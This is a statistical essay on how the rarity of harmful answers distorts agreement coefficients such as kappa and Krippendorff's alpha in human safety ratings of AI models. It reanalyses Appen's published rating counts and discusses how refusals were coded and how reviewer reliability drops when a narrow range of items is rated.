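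*Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) defines kappa in a way that covers such cases. In this definition, each answer has its own probability of getting a harmful label, which is the share of a large pool of raters who would mark it harmful. Kappa is the variance of that probability across answers, divided by P(1 − P). The formula above is the special case with only two probabilities, Se for every harmful answer and 1 − Sp for every safe one. If answers also vary in difficulty within those two groups, the numerator grows and the denominator doesn't change, so the true kappa is higher than the formula predicts.

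How much higher? Keep the average false-alarm rate at 3%, but suppose that all the false alarms fall on a tenth of the safe answers, such as violent fiction or frank medical advice, each with a 30% chance of a harmful label. Kraemer's definition then gives the right-hand column:

| Harmful rate | Kappa, false alarms scattered | Kappa, false alarms on borderline answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
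| 10% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 2% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.28 |

When raters find the same answers difficult, kappa still falls as harmful answers become rarer, but less steeply, and it doesn't reach zero. In the bottom row, no answer is harmful, so every harmful label is a mistake. Kappa is still 0.28 there because the raters partly agree on which safe answers look bad. This shared difficulty also makes kappa a worse guide to whether the labels are right.

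Thompson and Walter likewise warned that the errors in paired measurements might not be independent. In harm labelling, two raters may have had the same training or misread the guidelines in the same way, and either would raise kappa. If one rater knows chemistry and the other knows the law, however, each will miss harm that the other catches, and kappa will be lower than the formula predicts.

The assumption that error rates stay fixed as harm becomes rare causes more trouble. Uebersax also worked through a model in which raters get the clear cases right and guess on the rest, calling a doubtful case positive as often as positives occur in the sample. With 80% of the positive cases and 80% of the negative ones clear, kappa was 0.80 at every prevalence from 10% to 90%. With sensitivity and specificity both fixed at 0.80, it was 0.36 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.17 at 10%. The prevalence effect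 vanished in the guessing model because raters called a smaller share of doubtful cases positive when positives were rarer. Their specificity works out at 0.90 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.98 at 10%.

Raters of AI answers might adapt in the same way if they know or come to sense that a model is very safe. This is less likely in the Appen study, whose annotators did not know which model had written an answer. It is more likely when raters finish one model's answers before starting the next, as the clinicians in the Spring Health study did. The size of the prevalence effect may therefore depend on the order in which raters see the answers.

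Uebersax concluded that there was little point in developing formulas to correct kappa for prevalence, since many combinations of case difficulty and rater behaviour lead to the same value. For example, the two careful raters have a kappa of 0.33 when 2% of answers are harmful, but two much worse raters, right only 79% of the time, would have the same kappa when half the answers are harmful.

### Two paradoxes, and the one that matters here

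In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two apparent paradoxes in kappa, and much of the later literature responds to them. Both concern the raters' marginal totals, the number of cases that each rater puts in each category. Hertzberg, Xu and Haber (2006), in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*, call the totals balanced if both raters split the cases about evenly, and symmetrical if both favour the same category. The first paradox is that two tables with the same observed agreement can have very different kappas, and kappa is lower in the table where both raters strongly favour the same category. The second is that kappa can be higher when the raters favour opposite categories than when they favour the same one.

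Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate the paradoxes with tables of 100 cases along the lines of Feinstein and Cicchetti's:

| Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
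| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The top two rows show high agreement with low kappa. Agreement is 85% in both, but in the row with a kappa of 0.32 the raters say yes to 90 and 85 of the cases. In the third row they agree on 90 cases, but kappa is slightly negative. Each rater says no five times, never about the same case, so there is no evidence that they can recognise a "no". The common label here is "yes", whereas for harm labels it is usually "safe", but renaming the labels doesn't change kappa.

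In the bottom two rows, agreement is 60% in both, but kappa doubles when the raters differ more in how often they say yes. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says yes to 60 cases and the other to 70, and 0.26 when the other says yes to 30. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this property of Cohen's kappa a defect.

Part of this increase is the prevalence effect. Gwet calculated Scott's pi for the same two tables and got 0.12 and 0.19. Pi pools the raters' labels and does not account for differences between their habits, so it can only have risen because the pooled share of yes labels moved from 65% to 45%, which is closer to an even split. The raters' different habits explain only the remaining gap between a pi of 0.19 and a kappa of 0.26.

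The paradox of high agreement with low kappa matters most for comparing rated models, because models can differ enormously in how many of their answers are harmful. The same panel may produce balanced labels for one model and very lopsided ones for another. Raters also differ in strictness, but they mostly carry those differences from model to model. Differences in strictness also can't raise Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha the way they raise Cohen's kappa, because both use pooled labels, and evaluations with more than two raters tend to use one or the other. These differences would matter more in a study with two raters and Cohen's kappa, particularly if the strict and the lenient rater disagreed about one model's borderline answers but agreed about another's.

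Using more than two raters does not prevent low kappa when nearly every label is the same. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which generalises Fleiss's kappa, notes that all kappa-like measures can be low or even negative when observed and chance agreement are both high.

The paradox also turns up in real data. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify the same 57 clinical trials in several ways. When they sorted the trials into good and poor quality, each evaluator put between 22 and 25 trials in the poor group, observed agreement was 0.871 and kappa was 0.735. When they recorded whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, they chose "community" only 4, 0 and 6 times. Observed agreement was 0.842 and kappa was 0.042. (That 0.842 is probably the share of trials on which all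 three agreed, because the counts imply that pairs of evaluators matched at least 88% of the time.)

The same evaluators assessed the same trials on both questions, which is close to having one panel rate two models, although the questions may not have been equally hard. On a third question, about the design of the trial, Zec and colleagues thought the evaluators had favoured the most common design partly because they lacked the expertise to recognise the others. Lopsided labels therefore don't prove that the material is lopsided, because raters who miss subtle harm will also produce many safe labels.

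*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reports a case where a low kappa depends on very few observations. Two examiners labeled 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 (88%). Kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 matches were "yes". When the researchers changed the matches to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

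### From yes-or-no labels to a graded scale

The yes-or-no formula doesn't fully explain the Appen results. For fixed error rates, it gives the same kappa for any two models with the same share of harmful labels, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had very different alphas despite having almost the same share of ratings above 1. On a graded scale, alpha also depends on how far above 1 the ratings go.

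The same reasoning applies to scores if we replace the variance of a 0-or-1 label with the variance of the score. Fleiss, Nee and Landis (1979) showed in *Large sample variance of kappa in the case of different sets of raters* that kappa equals an intraclass correlation, apart from terms that vanish as the number of cases grows. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) extended earlier work by Fleiss and showed that four estimators, including Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa, are both measures of chance-corrected agreement and intraclass correlations. Krippendorff's alpha with interval distance, which is used for scores, is also very nearly an intraclass correlation.

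The reason is that the average squared difference between two numbers drawn at random from a set is twice the variance of the set. Interval distance is a squared difference, so alpha's observed disagreement is twice the variance within answers, and its expected disagreement is about twice the total variance, which for one model's answers is the spread of ratings. The twos cancel:

α ≈ 1 − (variance within answers / total variance) = variance between answers / total variance

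If one model's answers all get similar scores, the total variance is small, and the same amount of disagreement between raters makes up a larger share of it. Psychologists call this restriction of range.

In a hypothetical example, two raters score 100 answers from each of five models on a scale from 1 to 5. For every model, they give the same score to 80 answers and differ by one point on the other 20. For model A, the differences occur all along the scale, but for models B to E they are always between a 1 and a 2.

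| Model | Scores of the 80 agreed answers | Ratings above 1 | Alpha, interval distance | Alpha, ordinal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 at each score | 82% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 60 at 1, 20 at 2 | 30% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| C | 75 at 1, 5 at 5 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| D | 75 at 1, 5 at 2 | 15% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| E | 80 at 1 | 10% | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The raters never differ by more than one point, yet alpha ranges from 0.95 to below zero. Ford and colleagues left unclear why near misses should lower a coefficient that gives credit for them. The reason is that a near miss is only near relative to the range of scores in use. If almost every rating is a 1 or a 2, a difference of one point is as large as differences get.

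Models C and D have the same exact agreement and the same share of ratings above 1. They differ only in five answers, which both raters scored 5 for model C and 2 for model D. With interval distance, scoring those answers 5 instead of 2 raises alpha from 0.22 to 0.88. A few severely harmful answers that everyone recognised could therefore explain why GPT-4o's alpha was so much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But with ordinal distance, the same change raises alpha only to 0.30, because hardly any ratings lie between 2 and 5. The explanation works well only if Ford and colleagues used interval distance, and they do not say whether they did.

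The table holds disagreement constant to show the effect clearly, but disagreement usually shrinks when a model is very safe. A rating can't go below 1, so raters have little room to differ over an answer that nearly all of them consider harmless. Alpha falls only if the differences between answers shrink faster than the differences between raters. This usually happens when the truly harmful answers disappear but raters still split over whether an answer is a 1 or a 2.

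### The same effect in grant review

The same problem has come up in research on the peer review of grant proposals. One study had reviewers score 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded, so they were trying to tell strong proposals from other strong proposals. The study found a reliability of zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14, and concluded that there was "no agreement among reviewers". Other writers then cited it as evidence that peer review was arbitrary, even though it included no unfunded proposals.

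Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, tested whether the narrow range could have produced the zero. They used two sets of scores covering the full range of submissions. In one, three reviewers scored each of 72 proposals to a biomedical programme for the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). In the other, an average of 2.79 reviewers scored each of 2,076 NIH applications. They measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the ratio that alpha approximates.

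The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.37 for AIBS and 0.34 for the NIH across all the proposals. Erosheva and colleagues then ranked the proposals by average score and recalculated reliability for only the top part of the ranking. In both sets, the estimate was zero when they kept less than about 70% of the proposals, even though the reviewers, their scores and the scale had not changed. The estimate was also zero for subsets from the bottom of the ranking, up to about 40% of the AIBS proposals and 45% of the NIH ones.

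So discarding the lowest-scoring third of the proposals was enough to reduce reliability from modest to zero. Reliability would probably fall less for rated models, because a safe model's answers are similar without anyone having selected them by their ratings. Erosheva and colleagues selected proposals using the same scores whose reliability they were measuring. This removed proposals with harsh reviewers as well as weak ones, which narrowed the spread of average scores more than the spread of quality. If quality followed a bell curve and reviewers' noise stayed constant, keeping the best 70% by true quality would halve the true variance and lower the NIH figure only from 0.34 to about 0.20. The grant data are therefore good evidence that reliability falls when the items rated are more alike, but weaker evidence of how far it falls in harm labelling.

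Some of the zeros also have a technical cause. The standard estimation method returns exactly zero whenever average scores differ less between proposals than expected from the reviewers' noise alone. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, this can happen by chance even if the true reliability is above zero. Erosheva and colleagues illustrated this with 55 proposals and three reviewers each, where a slightly unlucky sample was enough to produce a zero. Alpha has no such floor and goes negative instead, as it does for model E. A small negative alpha for a very safe model is therefore no reason to suspect that its raters deliberately contradicted one another or misread the scale.

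Erosheva and colleagues argue that reliability calculated over a narrow range of proposals is not a valid measure of reviewers who had to score against the whole range of possible submissions. In their view, zero reliability among the top proposals does not show that the reviewers couldn't have told those proposals apart if asked to do only that. The argument fits graded harm scales well. The Appen annotators' scale ran up to severe and perhaps irreversible damage, so it had few points left for small differences between nearly harmless answers. A low alpha for a safe model shows that this panel did not consistently separate the model's answers with this scale, but not whether a finer scale would have let them do so.

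### When every rating is the same

If a model produces no harmful answers in the sample and every rater marks every answer safe, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is (1 − 1) / (1 − 1), or zero divided by zero. Alpha is also zero divided by zero, since its observed and expected disagreement are both zero. Both coefficients are undefined because ratings that never vary contain no evidence about whether the raters could recognise a harmful answer.

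Programs differ in what they return when every rating is the same. *ReCal error log entry #1* describes how the developer of ReCal, a program that calculates reliability coefficients, changed his decision about this case. He had reasoned that Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa were undefined but that alpha was 1, because zero observed disagreement divided by anything is zero. A colleague pointed out that the expected disagreement is also zero. In May 2009, the developer corrected the post and changed the code to report alpha as undefined too. Users then wrote in to ask what to do about an "undefined" result, and one thought it implied that something needed fixing.

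The choice matters because alpha is unstable near this point. Suppose two raters label 500 answers and agree that 499 are safe. If both also mark the last answer safe, alpha is undefined. If only one marks it harmful, observed agreement is 99.8% and alpha is exactly 0. If both mark it harmful, alpha is 1. A program that returns 1 for identical ratings would report perfect reliability when every label is safe, but changing one of the 1,000 labels to harmful would lower alpha to 0.

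## Is heavy refusal what lowers the coefficient?

Heavy refusal does not explain the low alphas in the Appen data. The models that refused most have the highest alphas, according to the rating counts Ford and colleagues published for every category, with flagged refusals counted separately. Van Doren and Ford had earlier blamed Claude Sonnet 3.5's low alpha on its default refusals. Frequent refusals could plausibly lower alpha by concentrating ratings at the bottom of the scale, which leaves little to agree about.

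| Rated model | Flagged as default refusal | Other ratings of 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 to 5 | Alpha (2026 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 0.936 |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 26.1% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 0.912 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 30.2% | 7.8% | 30.9% | 0.862 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 76.5% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 0.280 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 35.5% | 9.0% | 53.4% | 0.691 |
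| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 79.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 0.360 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 44.3% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 0.620 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73.0% | 13.9% | 12.7% | 0.276 |

The rank correlation between the share of refusals and alpha is 0.83, so models that refuse more tend to have higher alphas. This is weak evidence, because there are only eight models and the way Ford and colleagues coded refusals may have helped produce the correlation. But the results for individual models are enough to rule out heavy refusal as the explanation for low alphas. Annotators flagged refusals almost five times as often for GPT-4o as for Claude Sonnet 3.5, yet GPT-4o has a much higher alpha in both papers. GPT-5 has the lowest alpha of all, with only 33 refusal flags in 8,712 ratings.

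### Which model refused most?

In the follow-up's table of counts, GPT-4o ranks first for default refusals in the first phase and Qwen Omni in the second. This contradicts the text, where Ford and colleagues write that the Claude models had the highest default refusal rates in both phases and attribute Claude's safety to this. Their regression supports the table. After controlling for the prompt and the annotator, every other model was less likely than GPT-4o to give a default refusal. For text-only prompts, the estimated probability was 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. For prompts with an image, it was 0.83 for GPT-4o.

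The text may use "refusal" more broadly than the annotators did. They flagged only answers that declined without engaging at all, but models can decline in other ways. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used an automated judge to sort the refusals by style. These styles include bare refusals, which give no reason, and executed alternatives, which give substantive help with something safer.

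| Model | Refusals, out of 200 | Bare refusals | Refusals with an executed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 157 | 145 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 176 | 40 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 169 | 2 | 42% |

GPT-5 declined more often than GPT-4o on these prompts, although Appen's annotators flagged almost none of GPT-5's answers as default refusals. The prompts were different, but style is the most likely reason for most of the gap. GPT-4o usually apologised and stopped, which is easy to recognise as a refusal. Claude Sonnet 3.7 nearly always gave a reason, which was ethical in 150 of its 169 refusals.

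Li and colleagues did not test Claude Sonnet 3.5. If it refused in a similar way to its successor, some annotators would have flagged an explained refusal as a default refusal, and others would have seen a harmless reply. That fits Van Doren and Ford's chart, in which more than half of the disagreements about Claude were of this kind. Their explanation is stronger if the problem was how recognisable Claude's refusals were, rather than how many there were. Whether that could lower alpha depends on the scale.

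Heavy refusal could not directly lower the coefficient on the original five-point scale, because a default refusal and a harmless reply both score 1. If all 1,528 of Claude's flagged ratings had gone to harmless replies instead, its five-point ratings and its alpha would have been the same.

Refusing could still matter indirectly, because a model that declines avoids giving answers that would have scored 4 or 5. But a harmless answer avoids those scores just as well. Alpha also depends on how the model's other responses are rated. Among the ratings that annotators did not flag as refusals, 52% of GPT-4o's were above 1, compared with 12% of Claude's. GPT-4o tended either to decline flatly or to give an answer that raters often considered harmful, while Claude did both much less often.

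### Separating spread from disagreement

Alpha can be low because raters disagree a lot or because the ratings vary little. We can separate these causes using the published counts. If we treat the scale as interval, expected disagreement is twice the variance of a model's ratings. Multiplying it by (1 − alpha) gives the observed disagreement, which is the average squared gap between two ratings of the same answer.

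For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the variance is 0.52 and expected disagreement is 1.04. With the alpha of 0.534 from the first paper, observed disagreement is 0.466 × 1.04, or 0.48. The same calculation for all four first-phase models gives:

| Rated model | Alpha (2025 paper) | Expected disagreement | Observed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 2.48 | 0.45 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.794 | 4.35 | 0.90 |
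| Pixtral 12B | 0.689 | 5.17 | 1.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.534 | 1.04 | 0.48 |

By this calculation, raters disagreed about equally over GPT-4o and Claude, but GPT-4o's ratings were more spread out, with 9.4% at 4 or 5 compared with 3.2% of Claude's. If Claude's ratings had been as spread out as GPT-4o's, the same amount of disagreement would have given an alpha of 0.81. Raters disagreed more than three times as much about Pixtral 12B as about Claude, but Pixtral's ratings were so spread out that its alpha is still higher.

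Claude's coefficient would have stayed low even without the refusals. Excluding the flagged ratings raises expected disagreement only from 1.04 to 1.18 for Claude, but from 2.48 to 4.49 for GPT-4o.

We can check the interval assumption by recomputing the overall alpha from the data for the four models. Each model received the same number of ratings, so the overall observed disagreement is the average of the last column, 0.86. Expected disagreement across all 47,408 ratings is 3.95, which gives an alpha of 0.78, close to the 0.799 that Van Doren and Ford reported. This suggests that the split is roughly right, but it doesn't prove that they used interval distance.

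The narrow spread of Claude's ratings lowers its alpha under both interval and ordinal distance, but it fully explains the lower alpha only under interval distance. With ordinal distance, expected disagreement is about 1.6 times as large for GPT-4o as for Claude, down from 2.4 times with interval distance. Observed disagreement also differs, and is about 1.6 times as large for Claude as for GPT-4o. The comparison between models is rough because ordinal distances depend on each model's own ratings.

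Rating quality can also differ between models with equal disagreement, because the floor of the scale limits how far raters can differ. Two ratings can disagree only if at least one is above 1. Only 10.7% of Claude's ratings were, so at most about 21% of pairs could have disagreed, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. Raters disagreed roughly as much about Claude as about GPT-4o, even though the maximum possible for Claude was about half as high. Even careless raters could not have disagreed about Claude as much as they did about Pixtral 12B.

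The same calculation for the second-phase models gives an expected disagreement of 1.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.62 for GPT-5, 3.80 for Qwen Omni and 4.54 for Pixtral Large. Both Claude models and GPT-5 therefore have the narrowest spreads of ratings as well as the lowest alphas in the follow-up. The difference in spread also helps to explain the gap in alpha between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, since 57% of the ratings above 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were a 2, compared with 21% for GPT-4o.

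A wide spread doesn't guarantee a high alpha. Among the other five models, those with more spread mostly have lower alphas. The two Pixtral models, which raters disagreed about most, have the lowest alphas.

### When a refusal has its own level

The choice between counting refusals as 1s and giving them a separate level 0 could explain why the two papers report different alphas for the same ratings.

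Scoring refusals as 0 instead of 1 always widens the spread of scores for these models, especially for a model with many refusals. It also creates a disagreement whenever one rater labels an answer a refusal and another labels it a harmless reply. Alpha rises if raters mostly agree on which answers are refusals, and falls if they don't.

| Rated model | Expected disagreement, refusals as 1 | Expected disagreement, refusals as 0 | Alpha (2025 paper) | Alpha (2026 paper) |
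|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 5.17 | 5.36 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 4.35 | 6.05 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| GPT-4o | 2.48 | 4.19 | 0.818 | 0.936 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 0.534 | 0.280 |

The changes between the papers are what we would expect if the first counted refusals as 1s and the second gave them their own level. Pixtral 12B rarely refused, and its alpha barely changed. Qwen VL Plus and GPT-4o refused often, and their alphas rose. Claude's alpha fell, and it is the model whose refusals raters are known to have confused with harmless replies. With interval distance, its alpha would fall if more than about 16% of pairs of ratings had one rater choosing "refusal" and the other "harmless".

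The exact agreement figures support this reading. Ford and colleagues report 64.5% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. That can't be pairwise agreement on the five-point scale, where at most about 21% of pairs could disagree and agreement could not be below about 79%. With refusals as a separate level, 64.5% is possible. It would mean that 35.5% of pairs disagreed, and if more than half of those were splits between refusal and harmless reply, they made up at least 18% of all pairs, just over the 16% needed. (The figure might instead be the share of answers on which all the raters agreed, in which case this argument fails.)

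The sizes of the changes are harder to explain. With interval distance, GPT-4o's alpha could not have risen above 0.89 even if raters had agreed on every refusal, but the published value is 0.936. Claude's alpha could not have fallen below 0.46 if raters confused refusals only with harmless replies, but the published value is 0.280.

Ordinal distance comes closer, and the GPT-5 results suggest that the second paper used it. GPT-5 refused so rarely that how refusals were coded can't matter, so we can calculate the size of the average disagreement from its alpha and exact agreement. With interval distance, the average squared gap would have been about 3, which is hard to reconcile with Ford and colleagues' finding that large gaps were rare. With ordinal distance, the average disagreement would have been almost exactly the size of a step from 1 to 2.

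Suppose both papers used ordinal distance and only the second gave refusals their own level. Claude's alpha then falls to about 0.3 if 24% of pairs split between refusal and harmless reply, and GPT-4o's rises to about 0.93 if 4% do. Both shares are compatible with the published exact agreement. This is a reconstruction from summary figures, and the shares were chosen to fit. Appen could confirm or refute it from the raw ratings. The direction of the changes is more certain than their size. If the reconstruction is right, GPT-4o's heavy refusal raised its alpha, because raters could easily recognise its refusals and the separate level made their agreement on them count towards alpha.

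Appen has also published a third coding of the same 47,408 ratings. *Rewarding Responsible Restraint* (Bruccoleri, Ford and Van Doren, 2025) scored a refusal with ethical reasoning as 1, a default refusal as 0.5 and a harmful answer as 0. Although the raters' judgements were unchanged, ordinal alpha was about 0.65, compared with 0.80 for the original scale in the first paper.

Not all of that drop comes from refusals. The three-point scale merges the harm scores from 2 to 5, so raters no longer get credit for agreeing on how severe a harmful answer is. The scale also has no obvious category for an ordinary harmless reply. Annotators had flagged only default refusals, so the remaining 1s presumably all became reasoned refusals, whether or not they contained any reasoning. Bruccoleri and colleagues also report a much higher intraclass correlation of 0.97, but it is for scores averaged over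 the whole panel, not one person's ratings.

### Answers that are hard to judge

Refusal coding can't explain GPT-5's low coefficient, and a narrow spread of scores doesn't fully explain it either. Raters gave the same score to a GPT-5 answer 61.7% of the time, and shuffling their ratings at random across its answers would have produced a match 56.5% of the time. They therefore agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on which answers deserved more than a 1, even though they gave such scores more than a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the view of Ford and colleagues that some models' answers are harder to judge.

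OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle harmful requests, and the change may have made GPT-5's answers harder to judge. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. GPT-5 learned to choose between three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
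- a safe completion, which gives general guidance but leaves out the details that would make it dangerous
- a refusal with a brief reason and a constructive alternative.

In the next stage of training, the reward for a response was its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A severe violation received no reward, however helpful it was, and a borderline one received a partial reward. A flat refusal received little because it was unhelpful, so the model scored higher by giving whatever help it safely could.

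Yuan and colleagues asked two OpenAI models how to remotely ignite a compound used in fireworks. The older model, o3, supplied the electrical calculations. GPT-5 declined to give them but pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. One rater could reasonably score GPT-5's answer 1, while another could score it 2 because it helps a little with something dangerous. Raters have much less room to disagree about a flat refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

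This training could lower alpha because raters are likely to disagree about limited answers, and because the remaining failures are milder, which narrows the spread of ratings. Yuan and colleagues found that an automated grader rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of the unsafe answers GPT-5's reasoning version gave to biology prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The Appen ratings changed in the expected direction. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, default refusals fell from 62.8% of ratings to 0.4%, and other ratings of 1 rose from 17.9% to 73.0%. The share of 2s more than tripled, while the share of 4s and 5s fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. The panel also changed, but it didn't simply give more 2s to every newer model. The share of 2s fell slightly between the two Qwen models, though it rose from 4.9% to 11.0% between the two Claude models. As far as is known, Anthropic did not use OpenAI's method,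 but Yuan and colleagues note that it has reported a similar preference for responses that are both safe and more helpful.

Other evaluations also find more disagreement over answers that are neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), a human labelled a sample of answers without seeing the automated labels. The two sets of labels matched on all 37 answers that a simple rule had labelled refusals and all 14 that a judge model had labelled harmful compliance. But they matched on only 15 of 25 extra answers that the judge had labelled either safe or a failure to understand the prompt. The researchers picked those 25 from types of input they wanted to examine more closely, so 60% is not an estimate for in-between answers generally. Also, many of the disagreements were about whether the model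 had understood the question, not about harm.

*BanglaShield* (2026) offers a more extreme case. Two automated judges assessed 24,267 answers to prompts in Bangla. They agreed 81.9% of the time on whether the model had behaved correctly, but only 48.2% of the time on whether it had complied, which is below the 50% expected from coin tosses. They disagreed mainly because they treated partial and redirecting answers differently. A judge might also mark an answer as compliant and then give it a compliance degree of 0. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from a badly defined question than from answers that were hard to judge.

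In *Beyond Creed* (2026), two automated judges labelled answers to harmful requests as refusal, compliance or borderline. Their kappa was 0.637 with all three labels and 0.705 with only two. It also varied with the rated model: 0.806 for Llama, 0.722 for Gemma and 0.578 for Qwen. Qwen's answers may have been harder to judge, but because of the prevalence effect, a different mix of refusals and compliance could also produce such a gap.

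There is also good evidence on the other side. Before Li and colleagues used their automated judge, two people independently classified 100 answers as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal, and agreed on every one. They also had a kappa of 0.96 on whether a refusal came with an executed alternative, the kind of answer that should be hard to label consistently. Both coders had co-written the study and refined the definitions over three rounds of practice, so ordinary annotators would probably agree less. They were also judging whether the answer did what the user had asked, which is easier to define than harm.

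Still, this result makes it hard to treat ambiguity as a fixed property of a model's answers. Appen's annotators had to decide whether limited help counted as "no harm or negative impact" or "minor, negligible impact", and the scale's wording gave them little guidance. A clearer rule for partial help might have brought their scores for GPT-5 closer together without any change to the answers. But GPT-5 would still have given fewer severely harmful answers than GPT-4o, so its ratings would still have had less spread.

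## Does any agreement coefficient avoid the problem?

No agreement coefficient gives a panel the same score on every model. Statisticians have proposed several that stay high where kappa falls, but these depend on the harmful rate too, and most of them rise as harm becomes rarer. Take the two careful raters from earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The formulas explained below give them these values:

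| Harmful rate | Kappa | Adjusted kappa (PABAK) | AC1 | Agreement on harmful answers | Agreement on safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 2% | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Although the raters are equally accurate on the dangerous model and the safe one, an evaluator comparing the two would conclude from kappa that the raters did worse on the safe model, and from AC1 that they did better.

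### Adjusted kappa and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) break kappa down into observed agreement, a prevalence index (PI) and a bias index (BI). PI is the share of answers that both raters mark harmful minus the share that both mark safe. *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*, a set of notes on their paper, defines BI for two raters and two categories as the difference between the raters' probabilities of choosing a given category.

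Their prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is the kappa of an imaginary table. The raters agree as often as they really did, but their agreements split evenly between harmful and safe, and neither rater is stricter than the other. Chance agreement in such a table is always 0.5, so

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

and the ordinary kappa follows from the three ingredients:

kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

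For the careful raters at a harmful rate of 2%, PABAK is 0.879, the prevalence index is −0.905 and the bias index is 0. Kappa is (0.879 − 0.819) / (1 − 0.819), or 0.33, where 0.819 is the square of the prevalence index. The lopsided labels account for the whole gap between kappa and PABAK. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin advised researchers to publish the bias and prevalence indices with kappa. That is better than publishing PABAK alone, which adds no information to observed agreement. In the University of York's example, PABAK is 0.60 both for observers A and B and for A and C, even though C said no every time.

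Despite its name, PABAK generally doesn't recover the kappa the raters would have had on a balanced set of answers. At a harmful rate of 2%, PABAK is 0.88 for the careful raters, while their kappa on a model with a 50% harmful rate is 0.76. They mislabel harmful answers more often than safe ones, and a sample with hardly any harmful answers can't show how much more often. PABAK does recover that kappa if raters are equally accurate on both kinds of answer. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, it is 0.64 at every harmful rate. But an evaluator would need to know the raters' error rates to be sure that this condition holds, and would then have little need for an agreement coefficient.

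The Brennan-Prediger coefficient (1981) extends the same idea to more categories. It assumes that a guessing rater picks each of the q categories equally often, so chance agreement is 1/q. It equals PABAK when there are two categories, and its value for a given level of agreement depends on how many categories the rating form offers. Agreement of 80% gives a coefficient of 0.60 on a two-way label and 0.75 on a five-point scale, even if the raters never use three of the five points. An evaluator could therefore raise the coefficient by adding severity levels that no answer reaches.

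### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, models chance differently, assuming that a rater knows the right label for some cases and tosses a fair coin for the others. Two raters can then agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and they match in half of those cases, so chance agreement is half the share of cases that involve a guess.

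Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimated it from the labels. If P is the share of all labels that are "harmful", the variance of the labels is P(1 − P), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when raters use both labels equally. Gwet used the ratio of the variance to its maximum, 4P(1 − P), as a stand-in for the share of cases that involve a guess. Halving it gives

chance agreement (AC1) = 2P(1 − P)

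With q categories, and π₁, π₂ and so on for their shares of the labels, it becomes

chance agreement (AC1) = [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + …] / (q − 1)

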